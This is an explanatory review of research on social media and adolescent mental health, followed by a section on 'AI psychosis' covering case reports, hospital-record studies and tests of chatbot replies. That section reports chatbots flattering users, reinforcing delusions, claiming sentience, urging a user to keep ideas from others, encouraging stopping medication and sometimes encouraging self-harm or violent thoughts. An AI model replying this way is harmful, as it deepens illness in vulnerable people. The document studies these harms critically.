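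The American children were younger than the English pupils, and their average use was still only about 1.2 hours a day at the end of the study. Parents reported the American children's symptoms, while the English pupils reported their own. The difference in age or in who reported symptoms could have affected the results.

The two teams would also have judged the same number differently. Nagata and colleagues called the largest effect in their American study, 0.09, medium, using a benchmark based on other studies of this kind. Cheng and colleagues cited the same benchmark but treated anything below 0.10 as probably meaningless, because unrelated things often correlate that strongly in large surveys.

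Two 2026 studies support the view that early, heavy use carries some risk. Shen, Girela-Serrano and colleagues (2026), in *Social networking site use, depressive and anxiety symptoms in adolescents*, followed about 2,350 London pupils. Those who used social networks for more than three hours a day at age 11 or 12 had 70% higher odds of clinically significant depressive symptoms about two years later than those who used them for up to half an hour. Pupils who used them for one to two hours showed no clear increase in symptom severity. Lost sleep seemed to account for between 11% and 33% of the link, depending on the measure. However, the analysis included only about a third of the original 6,590 pupils, and it adjusted for emotional problems at the start but not for family conflict.

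*The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* (Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues, 2026) used yearly surveys of 1,195 young people in Melbourne and adjusted for earlier symptoms, bullying, sleep and parental support. Using social media for more than two hours a day, compared with less than one, was associated with 6.3 more cases of high depressive symptoms per 100 teenagers a year later. Among girls aged 12 and 13, the difference was 10.8 per 100, with a margin of error from 2.7 to 18.9. The researchers call the overall increase small. If it is causal, about one in 16 teenagers who use social media that much has high symptoms because of it, which many parents would not consider small.

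Time online may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Affective reactivity to upward social comparisons rather than social media use*, published in June 2026, reports that depressive symptoms increased among young adolescents who reacted strongly to seeing people who seemed better off, while the amount of social media use did not predict an increase. *Navigating the adolescent digital playground*, a November 2026 analysis of part of the American cohort, reports that social media and video games together explained 0.4% of the variation in anxiety, depression and similar problems at one assessment. The link with social media was no longer significant after adjustment.

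### Haidt and his critics

Haidt brought the dispute to a mass audience in March 2024 with his book *The Anxious Generation*. He argued that smartphones and social media had "rewired" childhood by displacing play and time with friends, and that this had caused an epidemic of mental illness. He recommended keeping children off social media until 16.

In *The great rewiring* (2024), a review of Haidt's book in *Nature*, the psychologist Candice Odgers wrote that hundreds of researchers had looked for the large effects he described and had found a mixture of no effects, small ones and inconsistent ones. She cited an analysis of 72 countries that found no consistent link between well-being and the spread of social media. She argued that studies following people over time suggested that teenagers who already had mental health problems used the platforms more than others did, or in different ways.

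Haidt and his colleagues disputed that last claim in *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression*, published on After Babel. Nagata and colleagues' result, published a year after the review, supports Haidt's position, while Cheng and colleagues found no effect in either direction. Haidt, Rausch and Twenge have gathered the published studies in an open document, *Social Media and Mental Health*, since 2019, but the two sides still disagree after years of reading the same studies.

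Odgers, Haidt and Rausch agree on more than their exchanges suggest. Odgers supports stricter content moderation and wants companies to consider users' ages when they design their platforms. Haidt and Rausch concede that scientific debates never close and that readers should look at the other side's arguments. They now ask separately whether social media is a dangerous product for young people and whether it has harmed whole populations. Their case is stronger on the first question. A product can injure many of its users without causing most of a national rise in depression, and the evidence that social media caused most of that rise remains weak.

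### An average effect and a single death

Molly Russell died in November 2017, aged 14, and the inquest into her death ended in September 2022. In her last six months she had saved, liked or shared about 16,300 posts on Instagram, of which about 2,100 concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. The platforms' recommendation systems had shown her some of this material unrequested. A child psychiatrist told the inquest that the material would have affected her, but a Meta executive maintained that much of it was safe for children.

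After examining records of what she had seen online, the coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that she had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content. He found that the content had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". That is a low threshold, and it leaves room for other causes, including the depression itself, but it was still a formal finding that social media content had contributed to one child's death.

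The finding is compatible with Orben and Przybylski's estimate, which is an average over hundreds of thousands of teenagers, most of whom never see thousands of posts about self-harm. Some teenagers benefit from social media, for example by finding friends, and their gains offset others' losses in the average. A few deaths would hardly change it. Some teenagers could therefore come to serious harm even if the average effect is close to zero, though an inquest cannot establish how many.

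DSIT makes the same distinction and complains that people often confuse the two kinds of harm in public debate. It says that severe harms to individuals need urgent attention, but its own review covers only average effects. The distinction also affects the remedy. If the danger is content about self-harm reaching vulnerable children, regulators can act on that content and the systems that recommend it without waiting to learn whether an extra hour online makes the average teenager slightly sadder.

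### What Meta knew

Outside researchers had to rely on teenagers' estimates of their own use. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had its own records and a staff of researchers. In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published some of their findings from documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied.

In a 2019 presentation, Meta's researchers told colleagues that Instagram made body image worse for one in three teenage girls. Teenagers also blamed Instagram for increases in anxiety and depression. In March 2021, when Meta already had this research, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Congress that using social apps to connect with people could benefit mental health.

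Meta replied that the one-in-three figure applied only to girls who already had body image problems, and that on most other issues in the survey, more girls said Instagram helped than said it made things worse. Both points about the numbers are reasonable. The documents also did not settle whether Instagram caused harm, because asking teenagers what made them feel worse cannot establish cause. But they gave Meta a reason to investigate further, and publishing them would have helped outside researchers decide what to study.

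In 2020, Meta's Project Mercury experiment found that people who stopped using Facebook or Instagram for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. After Babel reports that one employee compared keeping such results secret to the conduct of tobacco companies. Meta says it stopped the project because the method was flawed and participants' answers reflected what they had read in the press. Such influence is a real weakness of this and other deactivation trials, but independent researchers could not judge it for themselves.

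| Meta's research | When Meta did it | When the public learned of it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys on teenagers' body image and mood | 2019–2020 | September 2021 | One to two years |
| Survey of bad experiences on Instagram | 2021 | November 2023 | About two years |
| Project Mercury | 2020 | November 2025 | About five years |

The second of these came from Arturo Béjar, who had worked on child safety at the company. Among Instagram users aged 13 to 15, 13% said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week, and 10.8% said somebody had bullied them online. These are reports of specific events, so they need less interpretation than a correlation between hours of use and mood. In each case the public learned of the research through a former employee or a lawsuit.

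### What official reviews concluded

In May 2023 the US Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, issued an advisory saying there was not yet enough evidence to conclude that social media was sufficiently safe for children. He cited research in which teenagers who used it for more than three hours a day had twice the risk of symptoms of depression and anxiety. A year later he called for warning labels like those on cigarettes.

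In December 2023 a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advises the American government, reviewed much the same research. It found that the evidence did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. It recommended better research and design standards but did not call for broad restrictions.

The two positions are compatible because the evidence was too weak to show that social media was either safe or harmful. Murthy required proof of safety, as a regulator would for a new drug, while the committee required proof of harm, so they reached different conclusions.

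DSIT's report followed in January 2026, almost fifteen years after the warning about "Facebook depression". Orben, who had already taken part in the dispute, led the 14 British scholars who wrote it, but they set out their method in advance. They found a small, consistent link between time on social media and poorer mental health, and some evidence that heavier use comes first. Only one of the seven earlier reviews they assessed was of high quality. They judged that researchers' ability to say whether social media harms young people's mental health across the population "remains poor", and they recommended new experiments and studies of policy changes.

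### Australia's age limit

Governments acted without waiting for those studies. In December 2025 Australia began requiring platforms such as Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. A company that systematically fails to do so can face a fine of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars.

The first official data came from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) reports that the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% in December to 42.1% in March, while the share who used social media with or without an account fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. The declines were statistically significant on YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok, according to Reuters' *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026). Most children who had accounts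 before the age limit had kept them or made new ones, which eSafety blamed on weak age checks.

A smaller study by the University of Newcastle in Australia followed 408 adolescents and found that more than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms after three months. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that between 15% and 19% of the adolescents used a fake account to get around the restrictions, while others borrowed a friend's or relative's account. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds but did not change among 12- and 13-year-olds, the age group in which the Melbourne researchers had found the largest risks.

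Some people feared that children barred from social media would turn to AI chatbots instead. The eSafety data showed no statistically significant change in chatbot use, as Holt (2026) reports in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*.

These figures measure use, so they cannot show whether the limit has improved anyone's mental health. If most children stay on the platforms, a study that finds no improvement will provide little evidence about whether social media is harmful. According to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*, the Australian government has defended the limit by comparing it to minimum drinking ages. In June 2026 it announced plans to double the maximum fine. Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye have moved towards similar laws.

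### The American trials of 2026

In the United States the courts moved faster than Congress. On 24 March 2026 a New Mexico jury held Meta liable for endangering children and deceiving users about its platforms' safety, according to After Babel. The next day a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child (Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026)). The jury also found that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud.

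The Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million, a trivial sum for either company, but thousands of similar claims were pending. The judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

A civil jury in California decides whether a company's conduct was more likely than not a substantial factor in harming one person. It hears that person's history and sees the company's internal documents. A plaintiff can win without a diagnosis of social media addiction, which no diagnostic manual lists. A verdict does not measure how often such harm occurs. Zuckerberg's defence that the evidence is only correlational applies to many of the population studies, but it did not persuade jurors considering a single case.

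Later cases mostly ended before a verdict. A Florida teenager dropped his claim against Meta days before his trial in July, after YouTube, TikTok and Snap settled with him (Constantin, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*, 2026). In October, Meta settled with another teenager during her trial (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026).

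In the largest settlement, on 26 August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to end claims by 52 attorneys general from American states and territories. The deal cut short a trial in which Zuckerberg was due to testify (Associated Press, *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). Of the total, $12 billion is guaranteed, and most of the rest depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar terms (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. Claims by individuals and school districts continue.

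Meta also has to limit teenagers' use at night, hide the number of "likes" from them by default, let them switch to a feed that is not personalised, and identify users under 13. Endless scrolling will remain. Some of these measures fit the research better than a ban. Limits at night address the lost sleep that Shen and colleagues linked to depression, and hiding "likes" might reduce unfavourable comparisons, though nobody has shown that either change reduces teenage depression.

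The settlement also gives an independent auditor access to Meta's raw data and internal documents. Jeff Allen of the non-profit Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so the public is unlikely to see the data.

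## AI chatbots: from a 2023 warning to hospital data in 2026

In August 2023, nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned in a psychiatric journal that chatbots might cause delusions in people prone to psychosis. He had no verified cases, as Dolan notes in *ChatGPT psychosis?* (2025). By comparison, the American paediatricians who warned about "Facebook depression" in 2011 had newspaper articles to cite.

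He reasoned that talking to a chatbot feels like talking to a person, even though the user knows it is a machine. This contradiction might feed delusions in someone already vulnerable, especially if the chatbot agreed with far-fetched ideas. He made up examples of such patients. One believed that a foreign intelligence agency was spying on him through the chatbot, and another believed that he had worked out with ChatGPT how to save the planet from climate change.

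| Date | Step | Months after ChatGPT's release (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | First widely reported death linked to a chatbot | 4 |
| August 2023 | Østergaard's warning | 9 |
| October 2024 | Lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old | 23 |
| May to August 2025 | Wave of press reports about delusions | 29–32 |
| November 2025 | Results of a search of Danish hospital notes | 36 |
| December 2025 | First case reports of delusions | 37 |
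| March 2026 | Test of ChatGPT's replies to psychotic messages, and analysis of users' chat logs | 40 |
| August 2026 | Case report of a patient with no history of mental illness or drug use | 45 |
| October 2026 | Vanderbilt's hospital estimate | 46 |

### Deaths, lawsuits and the press reports of 2025

At least one case predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In 2021 a British teenager broke into Windsor Castle intending to kill the Queen. Court records later showed that a chatbot's replies had supported his claim to be an assassin, according to the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?*. Counting from November 2022 therefore measures the time since chatbots reached a mass audience rather than the time since the first known case.

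The first widely reported death also came before Østergaard's warning. In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man in his thirties who had become desperate about climate change killed himself after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot on the app Chai.

The deaths of two American teenagers attracted far more attention. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who used Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, died in February 2024, and his mother sued the company that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who used ChatGPT, died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Two legal organisations filed seven more lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025, alleging addiction, delusions and suicide. A month later, 42 state attorneys general demanded that chatbot developers guard against "sycophantic and delusional outputs", according to Moore, Anthis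 and colleagues in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026).

A lawsuit presents one side's case, and the families' lawyers choose which messages to quote. But these families had a written record of what their child typed and what the chatbot replied, whereas Molly Russell's family had to piece together a record from her social media accounts. Such a record can show that a reply was dangerous, but not whether the child would have lived without the chatbot.

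Press reports about delusions began in earnest in the spring of 2025. *Rolling Stone* published an article on 4 May, the *New York Times* on 13 June, the technology site Futurism on 28 June and the *Wall Street Journal* on 20 July. One of the best-known cases was Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant who had asked ChatGPT whether reality was a simulation. He spent up to 16 hours a day on the conversation, and Dolan reports that ChatGPT encouraged him to stop taking his medication and told him he could fly if he fully believed it. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and his colleagues found 17 detailed cases in articles published between April and June, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025).

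Some of the people journalists described as previously healthy may have had undiagnosed symptoms. The timing of the reports is also hard to interpret. In late April 2025, OpenAI had updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, but withdrew the update within days because it made the model too flattering. Researchers call this tendency to flatter and agree with users sycophancy. Between May and June, monthly views of Østergaard's 2023 article rose from about 100 to more than 1,300. The wave of reports may therefore reflect more harm, more press interest or both.

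By then, users, relatives and reporters were writing to Østergaard about episodes like those he had imagined. He submitted a second editorial, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions* (Østergaard, 2025), on 24 July, and the journal accepted it two days later. Psychiatrists took longer to publish their own cases.

### The first case reports

In *You're Not Crazy*, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a 26-year-old medical professional who became ill during a conversation with a chatbot. They knew of only one earlier report in the medical literature, about a patient who became psychotic from sodium bromide poisoning after taking the compound at a chatbot's suggestion.

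The patient had depression, anxiety and ADHD but had never been psychotic. After losing 36 hours of sleep while on call, she began asking ChatGPT whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left a digital version of himself. At first ChatGPT replied that a chatbot could not replace him. She kept asking through a second sleepless night, and the replies became more encouraging. One read, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Hours later, doctors admitted her to a psychiatric hospital. She was agitated and believed she could communicate with her brother and that ChatGPT was testing her.

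She recovered on antipsychotic medication and went home after a week. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted her ADHD stimulant. Three months later, after losing sleep while traveling, she became psychotic again. By then she was using GPT-5, a newer model that she found much harder to manipulate, and the delusions returned with little encouragement from it.

Pierre and colleagues read the patient's chat logs and concluded that ChatGPT had helped to form her first delusion, unlike a television that a patient only believes is talking to him. But her second episode suggests that lost sleep and a stimulant might have been enough to make her ill.

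The other early report, *Machine Madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025), describes a 41-year-old man who worked long hours with AI and believed that unseen forces were targeting him because of it. He had a history of drug-induced psychosis, and tests supported his father's account that he was using cannabis and anabolic steroids. Caldwell and Ho thought the work had probably made him worse by depriving him of sleep. He left the emergency department the next day, so they could not see whether he recovered once he stopped working with AI. They submitted the report in mid-August and the journal published it on 30 December, so publication dates make doctors look several months slower than they were.

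Most of the cases published in 2026 had similar complications. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old, already diagnosed with psychosis, who was improving little on medication while he spent most evenings with a chatbot. The man in Shah and Morrin's report refused an antipsychotic partly because of ChatGPT's advice, though drug use was the more likely cause of his illness. His care plan later included the instruction "no ChatGPT".

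*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports on a 13-year-old girl whose parents confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages to a chatbot, going back three months. Some of the chatbot's replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a family history of mood disorders, drank highly caffeinated energy drinks, and probably had a viral infection. Doctors later diagnosed her with bipolar disorder.

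A Danish case report posted in August 2026 describes a case with fewer competing explanations. A student in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness and no drug use, had been using ChatGPT for everyday tasks. In early 2025 he uploaded about 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. Over the following weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT's replies supported these ideas and urged him to keep them from people who would not understand. He spent two days wandering the grounds of the Danish parliament before his family took him to hospital, where doctors found him manic and psychotic. Seven months after leaving hospital, he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

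His smartwatch showed that he had generally slept about eight hours a night, so severe sleep loss is an unlikely cause. But he was under considerable strain, with a thesis to finish, a dying relative and two parents who had just learned that they were seriously ill. Bipolar disorder also often begins in early adulthood, even in people with no family history of it, and seven months without symptoms is too short to rule it out. Østergaard, one of the two psychiatrists who wrote the report, was assessing a case that closely matched his own prediction. Both psychiatrists agreed with the patient that he would not have become ill without ChatGPT, but acknowledged that nobody can know what would have happened without it.

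The patient had mentioned ChatGPT in the emergency department, but staff did not ask him more about it. About six months after his discharge, he read a newspaper article on chatbots and delusions and contacted the journalist. His psychiatrist read the conversation only after that. It showed how grandiose his beliefs had been and helped settle the diagnosis.

### What Danish hospital notes already contained

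Østergaard and two colleagues also looked for cases in existing records. Their study, *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients*, first appeared in November 2025. It covered all 53,974 patients who had contact with the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region between 1 September 2022 and 12 June 2025, and the 10,712,856 notes staff had written about them.

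The researchers searched the notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten variant spellings of each, generated with ChatGPT. They found 181 notes about 126 patients, or about one note in 59,000. Two researchers independently read each note for signs that a chatbot might have contributed to the patient's symptoms, for example by feeding a delusion, helping someone with an eating disorder count calories, or answering questions about suicide. They discussed any disagreements.

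They judged that 38 patients might have come to harm. Delusions were the main problem in 11, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six and eating disorders in five. The rest had problems such as mania, compulsions, depression or anxiety, with fewer than five patients in each category. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their illness or easing loneliness, and 20 had used them for practical tasks. These counts are weak evidence of the balance of benefit and harm, because a doctor has more reason to record that a chatbot fed a delusion than that it eased a patient's loneliness.

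The search ended the day before the *New York Times* published its June article and less than six weeks after *Rolling Stone* published its own. The international press reports could therefore have influenced only notes from about the last 4% of the time between ChatGPT's release and the end of the search. Those weeks may account for more than 4% of the notes, because notes mentioning chatbots were becoming more frequent, but most of the 181 notes were probably written before the press reports began.

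Later in 2025 the Danish newspaper *Weekendavisen* looked for Danes whose delusions might be connected to AI and reported finding none. Hospital notes from Central Denmark, one of the country's five regions, already described 11 such patients.

Østergaard told Aarhus University that greater awareness of chatbots among staff probably explained part of the increase in notes. He also called the 38 patients "the tip of the iceberg". That is plausible because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, but the study cannot measure how many cases they missed.

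### The Vanderbilt study

Clinicians at Vanderbilt had noticed more patients arriving with delusions about AI. So Zachary Bergson, Julia Sheffield and their colleagues searched the medical centre's records from 1 December 2022 to 15 April 2026 for words such as "AI" and "ChatGPT". They kept only patients whose main diagnosis included psychosis, and three raters read the notes, according to an earlier version of the study, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*.

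Of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care, 73 met the criteria. The raters classed 28, or 0.013% of all patients, as having AI psychosis. Another 28 had delusions about AI, but their notes contained no evidence that they had used a chatbot. The remaining 17 had used one harmlessly, for example to look up recipes.

The raters also judged what part the chatbot had played in each of the 28 cases of AI psychosis. The Russian science magazine N + 1 gives the numbers:

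| Role of the chatbot | Meaning | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifier | Its replies made existing symptoms worse by reinforcing distorted ideas | 18 |
| Object | It became the focus of a delusion, for example that it was conscious | 6 |
| Catalyst | It set off symptoms in a person who had been healthy | 3 |
| Co-author | It developed a harmful story with the user over many exchanges | 1 |

The catalyst cases are the most relevant to whether chatbots can make healthy people psychotic, and there were only three in more than three years.

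Seventeen of the 28 patients (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 29% of patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use and 18% of those who had used a chatbot harmlessly. Sheffield told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages of psychosis are confused by what is happening to them and "hungry for answers", which could make a chatbot's explanations especially persuasive. Alternatively, doctors may be more likely to find out about chatbot use during a first episode, because they usually take a fuller history from a new patient than from one they have known for years. Patients with AI psychosis were also younger than the others.

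Most patients were in a first episode, even though most of the chatbots had only amplified existing symptoms. Only ten patients fell outside this "amplifier" category, so it included at least seven of the 17 first-episode patients. John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who had proposed the same four roles with two co-authors, uses "amplifier" only for patients with a documented history of psychosis or delusions. The Vanderbilt raters seem to have applied it more broadly, to include people whose symptoms had begun earlier in the same episode. For those patients, the difference between an amplifier and a catalyst may depend on whether the first odd belief came a few weeks before or after the heavy chatbot use, which a doctor's note may not record. Nobody has validated the rating system clinically.

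Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers pointed to that model's sycophancy. If cases had occurred at a steady rate during the study, about 16 would have fallen in that period. The excess could also reflect the fact that far more people were using ChatGPT by then and doctors had heard more about the problem. In addition, only 15 of the 28 patients were found through the search word "ChatGPT". The timing fits the idea that GPT-4o was unusually risky, but it is only weak evidence for it.

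### Why neither study gives an incidence

Incidence is the rate at which new cases of a condition appear in a defined group over a defined period. For AI psychosis, the most useful group would be chatbot users, but in both studies the number of patients who used chatbots was unknown.

Both searches also missed chatbot use that patients did not mention or doctors did not record. ChatGPT was the only chatbot the Danish team searched for by name, and neither team could include people who became ill and recovered at home or went to another hospital. The true number could therefore be much higher.

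It could also be lower, because some of the patients would probably have become just as ill without a chatbot. Psychotic patients have incorporated new technology into their delusions for more than a century. A 1919 paper described people who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them. A patient who adds a chatbot to an existing delusion may appear to have AI psychosis even if the chatbot didn't change the course of the illness.

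The 11 Danish patients with delusions amount to about 2 in 10,000, and the 28 at Vanderbilt to about 1.3 in 10,000. The similarity between these rates means little because the teams used different search words, definitions and periods. Shah and Morrin also cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, but this measures something different because it comes from an automated analysis of conversations.

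### The wave of patients that never came

When Torous began seeing news reports of AI psychosis, he expected a wave of patients at his Boston clinic. He told the Harvard Gazette that it never came, and that there was a general consensus in his field that people were not arriving at hospital saying AI had caused their illness. A psychosis specialist quoted in the University of Michigan Medical School's *AI and psychosis* also had not yet treated a patient with psychosis triggered by a chatbot, but he had heard of such cases and had started asking his patients about their chatbot use.

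Torous's observation is good evidence against a large epidemic among people who reach psychiatric care, because specialists would very likely notice if chatbots were making a substantial share of their users psychotic. It is weaker evidence against a rare harm. Vanderbilt's 28 cases were about one every six weeks across a medical centre that treated more than 200,000 psychiatric patients in the period, so a single specialist could easily work for years without seeing one.

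Patients may also not mention that a chatbot played a part, or they may mention it and nobody follows it up, as happened with the Danish student. Torous would not have recognised such a case from the patient's complaint alone, but he specialises in digital psychiatry and is more likely than most doctors to ask about chatbot use.

He does not deny that the harm exists, but he thinks chatbots very rarely make healthy people psychotic, and the Vanderbilt results support this. He complains that the press applies "AI psychosis" to any case that involves AI, which obscures the few people whom a chatbot may have made ill. He would prefer doctors to ask whether the chatbot was the catalyst in a particular case. That question is more precise, but the case reports show how hard it is to answer.

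### How chatbots reply to delusional messages

Researchers can study a chatbot's replies without waiting for patients. Elaine Shen and colleagues wrote 79 messages that a person with psychotic symptoms might send, such as ones expressing suspicion or grandiose beliefs. They paired each with a neutral message of similar length and wording, then sent all 158 to three versions of ChatGPT. Two clinicians rated how appropriate each of the 474 replies was.

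Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* (2026) reports that all three versions often replied inappropriately to the psychotic messages. In the free version, the odds of a worse rating were 43 times higher for psychotic messages than for neutral ones. For GPT-5, then a newer paid version, they were nine times higher. Dolan's *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* (2026) gives a lower figure for the free version in the same study.

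Odds ratios sound larger than the differences they describe. If 5% of replies to neutral messages had been inappropriate, odds 43 times higher would mean that about 69% of replies to psychotic messages were inappropriate, or about 14 times as many. That is still a serious failing, especially in the version most people use. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* notes that people at risk of psychosis may be more likely than others to be poor, and so perhaps to depend on the free version.

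However, the test examined single messages, whereas the people in the case reports had exchanged hundreds or thousands. It also could not show how a poor reply affects the reader. An earlier study by Yeung and colleagues used simulated users whose messages became steadily more delusional. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* says that the chatbots were especially likely to reinforce delusions that the user only hinted at, and many delusions begin that way.

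Moore and colleagues studied real conversations instead, collecting chat logs between September 2025 and January 2026 from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots or whose relatives did. Many came through a support group called the Human Line Project, and some had already appeared in the press. The logs contained 391,562 messages, too many to read by hand, so the researchers defined 28 features, such as a declaration of love or a claim to be conscious, and used an AI model to find them. They checked the model's labels against 560 messages they had labelled themselves. Its labels matched theirs almost as well as theirs matched one another's, though agreement was only moderate in both cases.

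Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained signs of sycophancy, and in 21.2% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in about a third of cases. Conversations tended to go on much longer after either side expressed romantic interest or friendship. The researchers note that such talk might prolong conversations, or that longer conversations may be more likely to include it.

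These logs show in detail what the chatbots wrote to people who became deluded, which no hospital study could show. But the researchers chose the participants because something had gone wrong, and they left out logs that showed no delusions. Without comparable logs from people who stayed well, nobody can tell whether sycophancy was more common in these conversations than in ordinary ones. If chatbots flatter most users and very few become psychotic, something besides flattery must help determine who does.

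OpenAI has replaced the models in many of these conversations, so the findings might no longer apply. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested this by giving newer chatbots the earlier parts of real conversations from 18 such users and recording how the chatbots responded. The newer chatbots still showed behaviour typical of delusional spirals.

### Proposed mechanisms

Most explanations start with sycophancy. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. On some theories of psychosis, patients give too much weight to evidence that confirms a belief and too little to evidence against it. A chatbot that always agrees would supply endless confirming evidence. Shah and Morrin cite research in which sycophantic chatbots increased overconfidence and made people's attitudes more extreme. This supports one step of the explanation,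 but overconfident opinions are very different from delusions.

Isolation may add to the effect. Friends and relatives usually object when someone's ideas become strange, and a person who spends the night talking to a chatbot hears fewer objections. The advice to the Danish student to keep his thoughts to himself resembles the distrust of outsiders that Osler and Krueger described in pro-anorexia communities, except that a person can use a chatbot at any hour without anyone else taking part.

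Østergaard has proposed a somewhat different mechanism for mania, in which the chatbot mirrors and strengthens the user's elated mood and keeps the conversation going when the user should be asleep. In 2025 he opened a new ChatGPT account and pretended to be in the early stages of mania. ChatGPT matched his enthusiasm and helped him write a pitch for a cryptocurrency whose value would follow the movements of the planets. He conceded that this was a single conversation and that he might have steered the chatbot.

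Pierre and colleagues suspect that people are at greater risk if they become so immersed in a chatbot that they neglect human company, or if they believe it has superhuman intelligence. Their patient understood the technology well, so knowing how chatbots work is evidently not enough to protect someone.

Heavy chatbot use could also be an early symptom of psychosis, like a sudden interest in religion or conspiracy theories, rather than a cause. Somebody in the early stages of psychosis sleeps badly, withdraws from friends and looks for explanations of strange experiences. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that people in a first episode often put such questions to search engines, and a chatbot is an obvious replacement. Both may be true of the same patient, if the illness leads to heavy use and the replies then make the illness worse. *The Parallel Consultation*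 describes a proposed "amplification spiral", in which a chatbot that adapts to the user's language and ideas helps elaborate a delusion it has failed to correct.

Østergaard has called for experiments that vary how readily a chatbot agrees with its users. These could use harmless false beliefs in healthy volunteers, but evidence on whether such agreement leads to illness will probably have to come from observation.

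### Suicidality and emotional dependence

Suicidal thoughts were the second most common problem in the Danish notes, affecting six patients. In the chat logs, Moore and colleagues confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts. The chatbots usually acknowledged the user's feelings, but in a few cases they encouraged self-harm. One of the 19 users died by suicide during a conversation with a chatbot. People may also turn to a chatbot because they are already suicidal.

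Companies changed their products before anyone had measured the risk. In August 2025 OpenAI described plans to direct users in distress to crisis services and to have people review conversations that suggested a risk of physical harm. Character.AI later announced that it would end open-ended role-play for users under 18.

Emotional dependence is harder to define. In American surveys, 16% of adults said they had used AI for companionship, and 52% of teenagers said they regularly did. Most of these people presumably come to no harm, and some may benefit. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a chatbot designed for therapy reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders, compared with a waiting list. Aquilina's 13-year-old patient, who had been lonely and bullied, described her chatbot as "like a replacement friend" and stayed up for five hours at night talking to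 it. Doctors have not agreed on how to decide when attachment to a chatbot becomes a disorder, and researchers on gaming spent decades trying to solve a similar problem.

### Where recognition stood in December 2026

AI psychosis lacked even provisional diagnostic criteria, so doctors diagnosed patients with existing conditions, such as a manic episode, bipolar disorder or unspecified psychosis. In *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"*, Hudon and Stip call the term a descriptive label and say they are not proposing a new syndrome.

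There was also still little research. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, published in August 2026, found seven articles on AI psychosis. Six were conceptual, and one tested chatbots on invented cases. The Vanderbilt team called AI psychosis "an infrequent but real phenomenon". *The Parallel Consultation*, published two months before the team's final results, concluded that the existing evidence could not establish that chatbots cause psychosis or make it worse. The team's results cannot establish this either, but they show that the pattern occurs in ordinary clinical practice and that doctors can identify it when they look.

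Clinical advice came before the evidence, as it had with pro-anorexia websites. Østergaard, Sheffield and Elaine Shen's team all recommended that clinicians ask patients about their chatbot use. If doctors follow this advice, records will contain more cases even if the harm is no more common, which will make trends from 2026 onwards hard to interpret.

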